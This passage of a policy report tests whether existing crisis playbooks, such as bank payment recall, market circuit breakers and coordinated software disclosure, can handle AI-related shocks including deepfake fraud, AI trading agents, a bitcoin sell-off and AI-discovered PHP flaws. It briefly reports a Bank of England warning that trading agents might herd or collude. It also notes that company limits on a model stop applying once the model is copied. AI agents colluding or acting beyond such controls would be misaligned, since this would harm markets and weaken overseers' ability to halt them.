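The fall is partly because the team took over requests about transfers from the United States to other countries in April 2024, and these are harder. The 2025 figures imply that banks froze about 52 per cent of the money in international cases and 61 per cent in domestic ones. The domestic rate is still well below the 2020 rate, so the international cases can't explain the whole decline. The FBI also notes a rise in cases where criminals take over a victim's bank account. These can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts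 at several banks, and each bank has to act before its part of the money is moved on.

These rates overstate how well recall works, for two reasons. They count money that banks froze, which may reach the victim late or only in part. They also cover only the cases the team took on. The frozen money equalled about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Many of the victims outside those cases reported too late, paid in a form that banks cannot recall, or never gave usable account details.

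Delay probably did the most damage at Arup. The FBI's process for recalling international transfers has a time limit, although its team may still try to recover the money afterwards. SecureWorld (2021) describes a 2020 case in which the team contacted the FBI's representative in Hong Kong about a $60 million transfer that was already too old for the normal procedure. A convincing deepfake can make recall less likely to work, even though the procedure is unchanged, because a victim who has seen a familiar face has less reason to check and so reports the fraud later.

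### Counting AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup fraud, accounted for only 135 complaints and $30 million, about 1 per cent of the $3.05 billion lost to that crime overall.

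A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This loose test can err in both directions. A victim who never suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention AI, while someone who lost money in a fake "AI trading" fund might mention it even if the criminals used none. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The $893 million is best read as the losses of people who mentioned AI, and the true figure for AI-assisted fraud could be several times higher or somewhat lower.

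British figures don't show how much fraud involves AI. UK Finance sorts the fraud its members report by type of scam, payment method and where contact began, and none of these categories isolates AI. The statement in its press release that criminals are exploiting AI to "industrialise operations" (UK Finance (2026)) may well be right, but it doesn't measure how often they use it.

### Fraudsters who adapt

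Unlike faulty software updates, fraudsters study the people trying to stop them. Critics can fairly object that criminals will learn from a published playbook what to avoid, and that AI will help them avoid it faster. There is good evidence for the first point. The Record reported from the 2020 figures that after the FBI set up its recovery team, criminals began using stolen identities to open bank accounts and moving the proceeds straight into cryptocurrency, beyond the reach of bank recalls. By 2025, more than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency. In AI-related complaints the share was about three-quarters, so recall is probably weakest where victims most often report AI.

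Defenders of the playbook can reply that fraudsters have always adapted to new defences. When British banks introduced one-time passcodes for card payments, criminals learned to talk customers into revealing them. Even so, the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record. Banks made each theft less profitable, and criminals responded by attempting more. Some banks also identify telephone callers by their voice, which voice cloning ought to undermine, yet losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53 per cent in 2025 to the lowest ever recorded. UK Finance partly credits the voice software, though it adds that fewer people now bank by telephone.

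The reply is persuasive about the kinds of fraud that banks can recognise, but less so about fraud in which the victim willingly pays the criminal. UK Finance separates the two. In *malicious redirection*, the victim means to pay a genuine person or firm, but the money goes to someone else. This type includes CEO fraud and false invoices, and Arup's fraud resembles it. In *malicious payee* fraud, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but for an investment, a purchase or a romance that turns out to be false. A name check is useless against this second type, and a warning often fails because the victim trusts the payee. These scams also tend to begin with small payments, so that larger ones look less unusual later.

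Losses to redirection and losses to malicious payees have moved in opposite directions. In Britain, redirection losses were about £139 million in 2025, under a quarter of all authorised fraud losses, compared with over half in 2020. Losses to CEO fraud fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35 per cent in a year to £437 million, and all four types of scam in that group reached record highs. The split is similar in America, where reported losses to business email compromise rose by only 3 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while those to investment scams rose by 89 per cent.

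This is fairly strong evidence that deepfakes have not yet made the defences against frauds like the one on Arup ineffective. If they had, CEO fraud and business email compromise should have been among the fastest-growing crimes. The evidence is weaker for scams that depend on long conversations, which AI can now conduct with thousands of people at once. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise they were defrauded, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began earlier, and today's scams will not appear in the figures for a while.

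### Whether losses are outrunning the defences

Total losses to payment fraud in Britain rose by 4 per cent in 2025 to £1.28 billion, still below their 2021 peak. Losses to unauthorised fraud, where a criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent, fell by 5 per cent, and banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Losses to authorised fraud, where the criminal tricks the customer into paying, rose by 19 per cent. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud losses were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, at £316 million, while unauthorised fraud losses fell by 2 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

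Victims have lost less than those totals suggest. They got back £354 million of the £576 million lost to authorised fraud in 2025, so their net loss was about £222 million, down from £325 million in 2021. Much of the improvement comes from bank refunds, which became compulsory for many payments in October 2024 but don't recover the stolen money from the criminals.

Whether the refund rules also reduce fraud is disputed. An independent review published by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that the regulator's policies reduced losses in their first year, Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported. UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds, says that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud. Both could be right, because UK Finance's totals include international transfers and payments by larger businesses, which the rules do not cover.

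Some evidence also suggests that attacks are growing faster than losses. The fraud-detection company BioCatch recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports feedback from banks that fraud was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally. They also said it was growing roughly in line with payments made through open banking, which lets other firms' apps start payments from a customer's account. The banks' feedback was anecdotal, and BioCatch has a commercial interest in alarming figures. Still, neither source suggests that criminals have found a way around the whole system.

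A much larger volume of fraud could still overwhelm the recall system. The Recovery Asset Team's caseload grew by 29 per cent in 2025, and the team handled fewer than one in a hundred of the online fraud complaints the FBI received that year. Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people who are being cheated in cryptocurrency investment scams, warned 3,780 victims in 2025, down from 4,323 in 2024, while complaints about those scams rose by 48 per cent. The warnings are valuable, since 78 per cent of the people reached did not know they were being cheated, but they depend on agents having time to make contact. If AI multiplied the number of scams tenfold within a few weeks, the procedure for recalling money would still be correct, but most victims would probably not benefit from it. The figures so far show steady growth, so nobody has seen how the system copes with a sudden increase.

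More staff and faster automatic freezes would strengthen the existing playbook. Stopping more scams before anyone pays would also help, but banks can't do that alone, because two-thirds of authorised fraud cases in Britain begin online. In one trial, a large online platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts when it used intelligence shared with UK Finance. Such voluntary sharing extends what banks already do. UK Finance also wants a law that would give online marketplaces new duties to verify sellers and protect payments.

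## The 2010 Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators blamed a large automated sale for starting it, but the program behind the sale followed one simple rule and was not AI in today's sense. Critics of the playbook approach object that AI incidents will move too fast for people to decide anything. Stock markets had the same problem in 2010 and dealt with it by deciding in advance when trading would stop.

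### How prices fell and recovered

Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their account begins with a single large sale, which an investment firm started at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous. The firm was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of similar size, in which the firm also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

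The rule was dangerous because heavy trading does not mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The price had dropped more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

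At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, notes that Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price at 2:47:15, almost two minutes after futures trading resumed. Many firms' own trading systems were set to stop dealing when prices moved too far. Each firm was acting sensibly, but together they removed most of the buyers from the market. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, and computers sent the orders to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and were not following the same rule. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, because some dealers who had to quote a price at all times had posted absurd ones they never expected anyone to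 accept.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, before recovering to end the day down 348 points. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had been made at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier. They chose the 60 per cent cut-off after the crash, so investors who had sold at a 55 per cent discount bore the loss.

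The five-second pause supports the argument that a playbook can be based on a crisis's effects, without a diagnosis of its cause. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with placing fake orders that day, and economists still disagree about how much the large sale contributed. Pausing trading did not require any of this information. A single recovery is weak evidence that the pause caused it, though the timing suggests a connection.

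### The rules that followed

Regulators introduced market-wide trading halts, or *circuit breakers*, after the crash of 1987, in which prices fell 23 per cent, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. But in 2010 the halts took effect only if the Dow fell by at least 10 per cent, so they did not stop trading on 6 May. In 2012, according to JD Supra's summary, the SEC approved lower thresholds based on the S&P 500. It also approved limits on single shares, known as *limit up-limit down*.

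The table shows when each halt would start. The examples assume that the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 the day before and that a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the previous five minutes.

| Halt | Trigger | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single share | The price is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, normally 5% either side of the five-minute average | Sellers offer the share at $95 and find too few buyers | Five-minute pause in that share |
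| Level 1 | Index falls 7% before 3:25 p.m. | 5,580 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Level 2 | Index falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 5,220 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Level 3 | Index falls 20% at any time | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

If the index reached 5,580 at 3:30 p.m., trading would continue because the market closes at four. The bands for single shares are wider for smaller companies and for very cheap shares. Nobody can trade outside a band, which rules out another sale at one cent. The bands apply on every exchange, so traders can no longer avoid them by having a computer send the order elsewhere.

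Automatic halts cover the minutes in which nobody could make a considered decision. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) describes the powers authorities also have to pause or stop trading at their discretion.

### How well the halts have worked

The market-wide halts were first seriously tested under the new thresholds in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic and a dispute between oil producers sent share prices down. Level 1 halts stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, examined detailed trading data around the four halts and found that share returns stabilised on average afterwards. It announced the results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, and Markets Media also reported them in *Circuit Breakers Effective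 for Managing Volatility* (2022). The trading firm Optiver agrees in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the halts worked well, but points out that the coordinated rules do not apply before the market opens.

This is useful evidence for transfer, because rules that regulators had revised after a crash involving trading software helped during a pandemic. But prices often settle after an extreme move whether or not anyone stops trading, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. The judgments also come largely from the industry that operates the halts. The official study, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), was the work of exchange representatives with advisers from firms such as BlackRock. Halts give people time, but the outcome depends on how they use it, and these halts slowed the fall without ending it. On 16 March the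 index closed about 12 per cent down, and it kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced open-ended bond purchases.

The single-share limits worked much less well on 24 August 2015. Fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling as the American market opened, and the limits triggered more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. Most of these products are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but this is difficult when trading in the fund or some of its holdings has stopped. Some funds therefore sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

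SEC staff found several causes, including orders to sell at any price. Some of the causes lay in the safeguards. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that opening procedures and trading rules had made the swings worse, and the law firm Katten noted that exchanges lacked a uniform approach. Each halt followed its rule, but the designers had focused on protecting one share at a time and had not dealt adequately with hundreds of linked products stopping and restarting at different times.

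China's experience in January 2016 was worse still. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. On 4 January the index fell 5 per cent and trading stopped. When trading restarted, investors rushed to sell before a second halt could stop them from selling, and the index reached the 7 per cent limit in seven minutes (Bloomberg, *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, 2016).

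On 7 January the rule closed the market again, after 13 minutes. The authorities suspended it that night. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of the country's markets. A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

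Traders call this a *magnet effect*, because the price seems drawn towards the threshold. Hong Hao, a strategist quoted in The Irish Times' *Less-than-stellar start for China's stock markets*, blamed it on the tight limits. China left two percentage points between its first halt and closing the market. The United States leaves six points between Level 1 and Level 2, and another seven before the market closes, so an American investor has less reason to panic when trading restarts after a first halt.

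China's trading halts made a crisis worse within a week of their adoption, even though the idea was well known and had been designed for stock markets. The general lesson, to stop trading briefly when prices fall very fast, may well have been sound, but the thresholds did not suit China's market. Anyone adapting trading halts to AI would have to choose new thresholds with far less experience to go on.

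### AI agents that trade alike

Central banks now worry that AI agents could all sell at once. In 2010, trading firms ran separate systems, but many of these systems stopped buying at the same moment because the firms had set similar limits. AI could make such similarities more common if many firms build their agents on the same few models and feed them the same news.

Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England was using simulations to study whether AI "herding" could worsen a sell-off. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published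 later that month, added that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both single agents and groups of them.

These are warnings about what could happen, and none describes a crash that AI agents have caused. Herding is also not inevitable, because firms give their agents different goals and risk limits, and an agent told to look for bargains might buy while others sell. Nobody can yet say whether agents in a crisis would mostly herd or offset one another's trades.

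A trading halt would work the same way whether people, simple programs or AI agents were selling, because price movements trigger it. How much it would help depends on why the agents were selling. If they sold because prices were falling, a pause would break the loop, as it seems to have done in 2010. If they had all read the same bad news and drawn the same conclusion, they could start selling again as soon as the market reopened. Agents that knew the thresholds might also rush to sell before a halt, producing in seconds the magnet effect that took Chinese investors seven minutes.

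Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed new rules in a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June 2026. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, argued that central banks must adapt fast so that the next technological surprise does not become a test of financial stability. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, reports that she thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an AI agent does. Seers also notes that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, and that Breeden now saw possible gaps in them. Her doubts count against the strong form of the transfer claim because they come from an institution that used to defend it.

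Even so, the measures under consideration are mostly familiar. The Bank is exploring market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened the financial system, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A circuit breaker with different thresholds would be a stronger version of an existing measure. A power to switch off particular AI agents at many firms at once would probably be new, because someone would need to identify the agents and have the authority to stop them. It would also risk switching off buyers during a crash, a danger that 2010 made clear.

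The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has identified 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI, according to Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. But better practice inside each firm isn't enough, because a firm can manage its own agent well and still sell at the same moment as everyone else. Breeden similarly asks whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do.

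### The fall in bitcoin in December 2026

The clearest recent AI-related market shock came from news about what AI could do. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other agencies urged organisations to move faster to new forms of encryption, partly because of AI models that solve hard mathematical problems. Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed a new discovery affecting algorithms in current use. Neither the agencies nor the AI companies named the algorithms, and investors feared that someone might soon be able to steal bitcoin by breaking the cryptography that protects it.

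Bitcoin's price fell by nearly a third, from about $59,500 on the Thursday morning to $40,810 on Saturday 5 December, according to *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears*. Borrowing made the fall steeper, because many traders had bought bitcoin with borrowed money and trading platforms automatically sell such holdings when the price drops too far. *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported more than $4.48 billion of forced closures across cryptocurrency markets in 24 hours, most of them bets on rising prices. As in 2010, falling prices led computers to sell, and their selling pushed prices lower.

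In a joint statement that Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and Bitcoin rose to about $44,600. OpenAI researchers also denied a rumour that the company had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, thought the statement had done little to stop the losses and criticised the vague and contradictory messages before it. Bitcoin was then trading at around $46,500, still over 40 per cent below its early September level. It had been weak before the news, so AI does not explain the whole decline.

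No single authority could have halted all Bitcoin trading, which runs around the clock on many platforms in many countries. If one platform had paused, its customers could have sold elsewhere, much as orders moved away from the New York Stock Exchange in 2010. A pause might have interrupted the forced selling, but the fear lasted for days, and investors lacked reliable information about the threat.

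A halt would also not have protected the bitcoin itself. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins sit in wallets whose public keys are exposed, so anyone who could work out the matching private keys could steal them. He thought the problem could be solved, but that a fix would be harder to coordinate because nobody is in charge of bitcoin.

### Setting a brake before the crisis

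Critics are right that nobody could have made a considered decision in the seconds before the Chicago exchange paused trading. Defenders reply that nobody had to, because people had made the decision earlier and written it into software. This is an unusually complete form of pre-authorised power, and it answers the objection wherever someone can build a similar automatic halt. Three conditions made such a halt possible in stock markets.

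A halt works only if the harmful activity must pass through a central venue, or a group of venues that follow one rule. It also needs a measurable trigger. Share prices are public and exchanges record them continuously, so a computer can detect at once that an index has fallen 7 per cent. Finally, the system needs a safe state to pause in. Investors dislike being unable to sell for 15 minutes, but the companies they own carry on as normal, so a false alarm does fairly little harm.

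The table applies these conditions to several possible AI shocks.

| AI shock | Central venue | Measurable trigger | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sell shares together | Exchanges under common rules | Price | Yes, for a short time |
| AI news causes a run on bitcoin | None | Price | Partly, since trading can pause but wallets stay exposed |
| AI helps criminals empty bank accounts | Each bank, for its own customers | Unusual payments, with many false alarms | Usually, though some genuine payments arrive late |
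| A faulty AI system destabilises a power grid | The grid operator | Voltage and frequency | Only if operators can run the grid without the AI |
| Attackers use a stolen model on their own computers | None | None that defenders can reliably see | None that defenders can impose |

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is a central venue for that model, and can set a limit on how much an agent may do before it stops. The limit no longer applies once someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere. Even on the company's own servers, the trigger is hard to choose, because a busy agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. The selling program of 2010 shows the danger of relying on an easily measured number, because it used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

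An intelligent opponent makes the choice harder still. A criminal using AI could spread the damage out so that every measurement stayed below a threshold such as 7 per cent, or could trigger the brake deliberately to shut down a service. A pandemic does not adapt to thresholds in this way, but banks already have this problem with fraudsters who study their checks.

A safe state is often the hardest condition to meet. A hospital can't stop treating patients for 15 minutes while staff find out whether its AI system is giving bad advice. It needs a manual fallback ready when the system stops, and an automatic halt is only as useful as that fallback. Without one, stopping the system faster may bring on the harm sooner.

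## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding software flaws to strain the system for repairing them. Security specialists can use their own field's procedures, which they have practised for decades, because AI mostly finds the kinds of mistake that people found before. The doubt is whether those procedures can keep up, since more flaws can come to light at once and attackers may need less time to exploit them.

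### Coordinated disclosure and emergency patching

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, and both sides agree to keep it secret until a set date. This period of secrecy, called an *embargo*, usually lasts 90 days, according to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). (The ESRB, or European Systemic Risk Board, watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole.) During the embargo, the maintainers confirm the flaw, write a repair, or *patch*, and check that it doesn't break anything else. They may also show the patch to companies that distribute the software, so those companies can prepare their own versions. On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the patch and a warning together.

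Once a patch is published, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, which puts every unpatched computer in more danger. Emergency patching is the plan for this period. An organisation has to know which of its computers run the software, and it should start with those that anyone on the internet can reach. Staff normally try the patch on a test machine, install it, and look for signs that an intruder got in earlier. If they can't install it in time, they can switch off the affected feature or take the system offline.

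Testing is the step people in a hurry are most tempted to skip. It delays the fix and so leaves computers exposed for longer, but the CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage an update can do when nobody has tried it on a few machines first.

### The argument from history

Kapoor and Narayanan think history supports relying on this kind of defence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI and jobs but thinks the risks of misuse justify extraordinary government action. Besides the computer worms, their main precedent is the free programs that search for software flaws automatically. Defenders had an advantage with these programs because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Defenders also paid for much of the programs' development. Kapoor and Narayanan think language models are a real improvement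 on these tools, but they doubt that the improvement calls for stronger measures than the earlier tools did.

The precedent is good evidence that a tool can help defenders more than attackers even when both have it, but weaker evidence about speed. The older programs found flaws, but people did most of the work of turning a flaw into a usable attack. The ESRB estimates that this took human experts days or weeks and takes the newest models minutes or hours. Defenders used that time to patch, so losing it could matter more than a rise in the number of flaws.

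Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this transition to be smooth either, because many schools, hospitals and small agencies are poorly defended. They want experts to use AI to test these organisations' defences, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Both measures would find more flaws, but a school with one overworked technician would also need help fixing them.

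### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This applied the logic of coordinated disclosure, which gives defenders a head start, to a tool that finds flaws. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, Mythos mainly shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which defenders had relied on.

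The head start was brief. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government forced its withdrawal for a few weeks that month, but a longer restriction would not have held back other companies' models. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and note that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months would be enough time to repair many flaws in a major operating system, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer receives patches.

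Glasswing also raised the question of who should get such a tool early. In ordinary disclosure, it is fairly clear that maintainers should be told first, because they have to write the patch. But a model that can examine any software is useful to everyone who runs software. Euro area banks had no access to the restricted models, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that talks between Brussels and Anthropic about wider European access had stalled for several weeks, and that Spain described them as deadlocked.

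The ESRB argued that giving only certain institutions or countries access to new models would fragment the EU's single market in finance, and it wanted the EU and its member states to have adequate access. Anthropic had good reason to keep the first group small, because each extra user makes a leak more likely. But existing disclosure practice has no rule for choosing among countries, so a private company made the decision.

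### What bank supervisors did

Bank supervisors responded quickly, mostly by strengthening what they already had. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Frank Elderson, a member of its Executive Board, told a banking conference on 3 June that tools like Mythos were a structural shift in the economics of cyber risk. He warned in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026) that attacks would become cheaper and defenders would have less time to react.

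Elderson's evidence that preparation helps came from before Mythos. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would cope with a severe cyberattack, and examined 28 of them more thoroughly. The banks had plans for responding and recovering, but some had weaknesses. By June 2026 the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the ECB's findings. Since 2023 the supervisors had also rehearsed their own response to a large attack, including what they would do if their own computers failed. Elderson noted that no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, and he credited years of work by banks and supervisors. That is plausible, but he also said that strong defences had led many attackers to choose less prepared sectors, which is a concern for hospitals.

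On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the banks the ECB supervises. Her position in the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), was very close to the case for transfer. She wrote that AI did not introduce entirely new risks but greatly increased the speed and scale of existing ones. She told the banks that the EU's rules on digital resilience remained valid, and gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for meeting the threat.

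The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and the readiness of outside suppliers, with deadlines and named people responsible. Over the longer term, Buch wanted banks to replace outdated systems and share information about flaws and attacks. She suggested exercises in which many attacks arrive quickly or a cloud supplier fails. She also postponed an annual questionnaire from September to the following February to free bank staff for the new work, a sensible step that supervisors seldom take.

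The ESRB published its warning the same day and was more worried. Its board had raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board expected AI to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. It warned that if too many critical patches arrived together, banks might have to choose between leaving flaws open and installing patches without testing them properly. It did not yet see a fully effective way to limit the damage if many institutions were hit at once.

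The two bodies broadly agree on the remedy but disagree over whether it will be enough. The ESRB bases its warning on how patching works and does not measure how many patches banks can handle. Buch's letter sets out what supervisors want, but nobody has yet shown that banks have done it. The Next Web thought banks were now expected to cut the time for patching critical systems from weeks to days or hours, but this is not an ECB target.

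Other supervisors moved at different speeds. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that American regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. In November the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA issued draft guidance on cyber risk. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the draft explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones. The FCA had received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month in a year and a half, though that total doesn't show how many involved AI.

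By December some people in the industry wanted more than clarification. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) describes calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Bank supervisors are limited in what they can achieve on patching, because a bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not written.

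### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, underpins about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers repaired two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI called the pair one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

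People had already found one of the flaws in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports this from a statement by the PHP Foundation, the charity that supports the language. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Some options would have broken older programs, and others would have required changes to many add-ons that outsiders maintain. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other duties. Work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation later called this "a structural failure", according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

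The flaws became urgent only in August 2026, after the review by AI companies. For the older flaw, AI's main contribution was therefore probably to show how serious it was. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that AI helped researchers build working demonstrations and helped defenders test the repairs. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because defenders used the same capability to learn which old flaw they now had to fix.

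The embargo was due to end at 14:00 UTC on 21 October but was broken early. A forum user later admitted to breaking it by accident, unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, which supplies software to businesses, also shipped the fixes early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and thought Chainguard was wrong to ship early. An early patch protects one supplier's customers but may help attackers find the flaw while everyone else is still waiting for a fix.

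Because of the leak, website operators learned of the danger before they had a fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the advice that circulated in those hours. One developer published temporary settings that might reduce the risk. When someone else suggested that switching off a single feature might be enough, Gina Peter Banyard, who works on PHP itself, replied that only patching would work and added, "I sadly know too much." The people best able to judge a temporary measure could not explain their reasons without revealing more about the flaws.

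The maintainers of PHP released patches for four versions on 21 October. Security agencies told organisations to update immediately or take their systems offline, according to *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among those that temporarily limited access. These shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken into the sites.

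Companies that run websites for many customers could repair them together. DreamHost, for example, said it had installed the patches across its whole network. Recovery was therefore much easier than after the CrowdStrike outage, when staff had to visit many computers one by one. A news site can also pause fairly safely, since readers can wait a few hours. A hospital that uses a web application to manage appointments would need another way to manage them before it could follow the same advice.

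Attackers were active before the patches arrived. The table combines reports that Tsai collected with the counts in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Most of this data comes from decoy computers that security researchers put online to attract attackers.

| Date in October | Who recorded it | What they recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon | One attempt against a decoy | Unclear whether it would have worked on a real system |
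| 20–22 | OffSeq | Attempts from nine internet addresses, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch | Attacks could not succeed on these decoys |
| 21 | Amazon | Several attempts before the patch, probably by different attackers | Unclear whether they would have worked |
| About 24 | Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity | An attack on a decoy running the version just before the patch | Succeeded |
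| 25 | Dream, a security company | Traces of a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI | Attackers took full control of 25 servers |

The 25 servers included systems in an environment linked to the US government, so the harm was real. But the feared wave of automated attacks had not appeared by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. There may be more victims, because a careful intruder can stay hidden for months.

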